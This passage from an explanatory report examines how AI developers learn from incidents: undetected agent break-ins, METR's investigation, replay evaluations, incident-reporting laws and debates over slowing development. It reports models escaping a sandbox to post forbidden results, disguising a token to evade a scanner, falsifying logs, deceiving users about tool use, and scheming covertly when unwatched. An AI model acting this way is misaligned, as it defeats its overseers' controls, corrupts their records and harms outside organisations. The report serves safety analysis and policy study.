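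Anthropic had no warning to pass on because nobody had noticed the break-ins. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out in a letter to the company that the April break-in went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The January break-in went undetected for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

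Such failures are easy to miss when a company reads only some of its records, as Anthropic generally did. Its July search covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six. A random sample of a tenth of those runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and someone would still have had to recognise the break-in.

### Who learned from whom

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, prompted, it says, by OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and found the three break-ins the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular and the organisations concerned, except for one that it had still not managed to reach when it published its account on 30 July. The speed is creditable, but it also means that Anthropic could have found the April break-in at any time in the previous three months if it had looked.

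It then urged other AI companies to search their own records. It also used OpenAI's published details to build a simulated test based on parts of the Hugging Face attack, and made such tests a standard part of its pre-release checks. AISI's contests, also based on the year's incidents, did something similar across companies. In each case, a failure in one company's model helped testers look for or find the same failure in another's.

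Both companies also paused some training. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model on 25 July, and later imposed a two-week pause on some training of models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic paused higher-risk training exercises on unreleased models for several weeks, becoming the second of the leading AI companies to announce such a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. By the end of August most of that training had resumed, but some exercises were still awaiting manual review.

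A pause gives engineers time to apply a lesson before the next model appears, but OpenAI's brief halt in early July had already shown that a pause doesn't guarantee they have found the right one.

### How the investigations compare with an accident inquiry

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They read about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, as well as messages between agents. Few accident investigators have had such a detailed record of what a machine did at each step.

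The record was so large that METR left much of the reading to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also tried to falsify their logs. METR found that they had succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither report explains the difference.

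METR was less independent than a public accident investigator such as Britain's RAIB. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general terms of the arrangement. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some of its editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. METR states in the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the text notes it.

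The limits on METR's scope matter more than the redactions. METR did not examine the escapes during training in May, OpenAI's own investigation or the changes OpenAI planned. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how its staff missed the warnings, and no outside opinion on whether the planned changes address the causes. RAIB's report on the Cambrian line covered those subjects. RAIB could not order changes itself, but the rail regulator followed up its recommendations for years, whereas METR could only publish its findings.

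METR has since proposed fuller investigations into whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour and whether a company's planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and narrower ones to give the public basic facts sooner.

Its agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information. Earlier in the year, METR had reviewed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The January break-in had already happened, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR.

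## Releasing AI step by step to learn from use

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was worried about misuse. It released larger and larger versions over the next nine months. The company later adopted a general policy, which it calls *iterative deployment*, of releasing AI systems in steps and learning from each one.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, says the company once expected AI to change abruptly from solving toy problems to transforming the world. The best a company could do then was practise for that moment by treating weaker systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI had with GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and says the way to make the next one safe is "to learn from the current system". Gradual release also gives the public time to adjust, as OpenAI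 had already argued in *Our approach to AI safety*. If the risks grow too large, OpenAI says it may limit a model to trusted users or release only things the AI has made.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the staged release of GPT-2 had already been iterative deployment. He also argued that the new statement inclined the company to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. By contrast, the FAA put the burden of proof on Boeing for the 777, requiring it to show why each known cause of engine failure would not recur.

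Iterative deployment works only if each system is similar enough to the next for experience with one to apply to the other. OpenAI is careful to call lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. But its argument is about steady growth in usefulness, and some dangerous behaviour can increase suddenly even while usefulness grows steadily, as the differences between Sol and Astra show.

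### Trying a model on staff first

In 2026 OpenAI applied the same idea inside the company. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited, monitored trial in which staff used a model that can work on its own for very long periods.

In one exercise, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules required submitting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to prevent it from posting there. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but six later record-setting entries cited it.

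In another exercise, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login token. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together when the program ran. A safeguard that checked one action at a time could have allowed each step.

OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. It then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, though OpenAI gives no figures. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

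OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it realised that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In it, the company said it had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards since restoring access. That statement can still be true, because the agents that broke in were taking a test that OpenAI's monitors did not cover. But staged release protects people only from harm that happens after the first stage begins. A model that can reach the internet may do harm earlier, while its developer is still deciding whether to release it.

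### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer can also find out how a new model behaves by giving it conversations that people had with the old one. OpenAI described an early form of this in late 2025 under the name "production evaluations". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the current method in five steps:

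1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated auditor to search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a way of measuring each one, and count how often it occurs. These counts are the predictions.
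5. After release, measure the same things in real conversations and compare.

The researchers tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tools or producing forbidden sexual content. They fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

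Across several releases, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, it was nearly as accurate to assume that the model would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The table compares this much simpler method with replay.

| Change in the real rate from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Kinds of misbehaviour | Replay was closer | The old rate was closer |
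|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| By less than that | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| All | 20 | 11 | 9 |

Replay was better at predicting large changes, which matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it did not beat the old rates overall on the researchers' main statistical measure. These results are some of the best evidence that one model's record can apply to the next. For nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, GPT-5.2's rate was already a good estimate of GPT-5.4's. The two models were closely related and these failures were fairly common, so the results provide little evidence about larger design changes or rare disasters.

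The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that a replay would have revealed it before release. But they predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the rates seen in real use, but the replayed rates were very different. Without that mismatch, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked mattered less than they had expected. Misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI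 changes its models' standing instructions while they are in service. Because of those changes, even a single model's record covers a system that did not stay the same.

Replay also deals with part of the problem of models recognising tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests.

AI agents are harder to replay because their surroundings change, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools. It gives that model the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to some network services. A third model then compares a real run with a simulated one and tries to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one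 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from chance. The third model was based on GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might still be able to tell the runs apart.

The method cannot reliably find very rare failures. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A service handling a million conversations a day would have that failure about once every ten days.

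Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 with the much older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, a surprisingly small increase given that the conversations were years old. Replay discards the old model's answers and keeps the situations people put it in, which seem to stay relevant longer than a record of how any one model behaved.

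### Permanent tests from past failures

Developers also turn particular failures into permanent tests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on a fixed set of difficult prompts based on cases where its existing models had fallen short. It had introduced such prompts because recent models rarely failed an older set.

These tests are poor at predicting behaviour in ordinary use. When the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models, they predicted the direction of the change in only seven of 13 cases, about as often as guessing would. Replay was right in 12. But the tests serve a different purpose. They can show that a known fault has come back, as could the list of old engine failures that Boeing had to work through for the 777.

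A permanent test can become less useful if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, because the model may have learned to pass that test without learning to avoid similar failures. OpenAI says that when its long-running model did better on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. Comparing test results with behavior in use is the right way to check for this problem, but the company did not publish the results.

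### Incident databases and reporting duties

Replays and internal tests mostly help the company that owns the data. Public records could let companies learn from each other's experience. The AI Incident Database, which anyone can search or add to, relies largely on news stories. It can show that a kind of harm has happened, but not at what rate, because nobody knows how much the systems were used. News stories also seldom identify the version of a model or explain why it failed.

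Laws in the European Union and California now require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents. The EU's AI Act contains the basic duty, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

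| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline for the first report | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Is the model identified? | Yes, though the Code does not specifically ask for its version | Not required |
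| Is the cause recorded? | Yes, in a root cause analysis | Not required |
| What the public sees | No general right to see the reports | Anonymised yearly summaries, due to start by January 2027 |

The EU list of serious incidents includes deaths, severe harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and major cybersecurity breaches (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). For example, a company must report serious disruption to infrastructure within two days, even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was responsible (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). It then sends an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

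Those deadlines are long compared with the life of a model. If a serious incident happened four weeks after a model's release and took two weeks to resolve, the final report could arrive more than 14 weeks after the release. Astra was the latest model in its line for about 11 weeks.

California requires much less. The report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. Most qualifying events involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The California State Assembly described a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would not clearly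 qualify.

California law also lets members of the public report incidents, but it exempts the reports from public-records requests, according to the text published by the law firm Sidley. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report, as it did for American pilots. But NASA removes identifying details from individual pilots' accounts and then circulates them, whereas a yearly summary is unlikely to give another developer enough detail to look for the same fault.

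Neither law requires separate reports of near misses. The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), note that the AI Act defines only a "serious incident" and creates no duty to report any other kind. Near misses can still enter the EU record indirectly, because a company reporting a serious incident must include connected patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm but did not. This definition is better for learning, since aviation and nuclear power got much of their information from precursors to accidents.

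The completeness of these records is hard to measure because there is no full count of incidents to compare them with. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that the records have gaps, since nobody recorded any of the four by Anthropic's models until the company searched its own files. Legal deadlines would not have helped, because in both places they start only when the developer learns of the incident. Under the Code, companies should also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, but these four had not appeared in any outside source.

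### If there is no second attempt

Airlines were able to learn from the Comet crashes because there was still time to ground the other Comets and warn other companies. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people would not get that chance with a sufficiently powerful AI. They say developers can practise only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. Their methods then have to work on the first system strong enough to do so, despite this crucial difference. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach if it fails.

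Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), had replied to an earlier version of this argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argues that researchers can learn before then by studying small versions of the failures they fear, trying out remedies and discarding the ones that don't work. He also warns that earlier failures won't force anyone to solve the problem, so a company could go ahead without solving it.

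The Boeing 777's history partly supports both sides. Its engineers learned enough from earlier aircraft to avoid an early disaster, but that experience didn't prepare them for the ice that caused one 777 to crash at Heathrow.

The disagreement can be made more precise. Suppose that a share *s* of the ways an AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe first appear as smaller failures in weaker systems, and that developers correct a share *f* of those. The share left uncorrected is

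$$1 - sf$$

If weaker systems reveal 90% of the dangers (*s*) and developers correct 90% of those (*f*), 19% of the dangers remain. Correcting 99% of the revealed dangers would reduce this to about 11%, but getting below 10% would require weaker systems to reveal more of them. Christiano's reply is persuasive about *f*, but Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about *s*, and a long record of successful corrections can't establish how large *s* is.

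OpenAI's long-running model illustrates why *s* may be less than one. The older models stopped when the sandbox blocked them, so their behaviour couldn't have shown anyone how a more persistent model would break out. They still gave some warning, because they had also set out to make the forbidden submission before giving up. A developer who asked why they stopped could have seen the problem coming. In AISI's hacking contests, too, the warning was in the reasons a weaker model failed.

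### Behaving well while weak or watched

A different worry is that a system might behave well because misbehaving would not yet succeed. Its good record would then be accurate but misleading, since its reason for behaving well would disappear as it became more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares think training is likely to produce systems with aims their developers did not intend, and that a capable enough system would understand when to hide those aims.

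Milder versions of this problem already exist. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. They conclude optimistically that current models still give researchers a chance to study the problem directly.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, developed with Apollo Research, in which a model could gain by secretly breaking rules or withholding information. Leading models from several companies showed this behaviour. OpenAI then trained its own models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. In the model o3, covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the training also made the models more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and the researchers found that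 this recognition reduced the misconduct. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

Replaying ordinary conversations helps detect models that behave well only while watched, because they apparently can't tell a replay from real use. Models that behave well only while they are too weak for misconduct to succeed would behave well in both, so predictions from the replay would look accurate until a successor had better opportunities. To study this, researchers have to create situations in which misconduct seems likely to succeed, and models recognise those situations as tests most easily.

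### Slowing down to learn more

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might attempt. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

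Amodei wrote that slowing AI development would have made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant extent. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to use the time to improve operations, alignment, testing and research into what happens inside models.

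This comparison partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. If people could learn little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may also learn little about much stronger models from today's. Amodei's case depends on today's models having crossed a threshold, after which the important failures are visible in milder forms. Because the models deceived people, evaded controls and in some cases worked together, the break-ins are good evidence that some of these failures are visible, but they can't show that all of them are.

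The case for more time per generation is stronger when the failures are already known. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January break-in. A developer that replaced its model every eleven weeks would release two successors and have a third nearly ready before it learned of such a failure. If it released a new model each year, it would learn of the failure in time for the next one. But a slower schedule would not have made Anthropic search its files any sooner, and OpenAI had weeks of warning in 2026 that it did not use.

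Amodei has commercial interests on both sides of the question, since Anthropic earns its money from new models, but a coordinated slowdown would let it proceed more carefully without losing ground to competitors. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

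The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he saw no explanation of why Amodei would realise this in time. Anyone relying on experience to make AI safe has to answer that objection. The FAA dealt with the same problem for twin-engined airliners by setting limits on engine shutdowns in advance. AI developers could announce, before training a model, what rate of sandbox escapes or deception would make them delay it. They would need a reliable way to measure that rate in models that may recognise that they are being tested.
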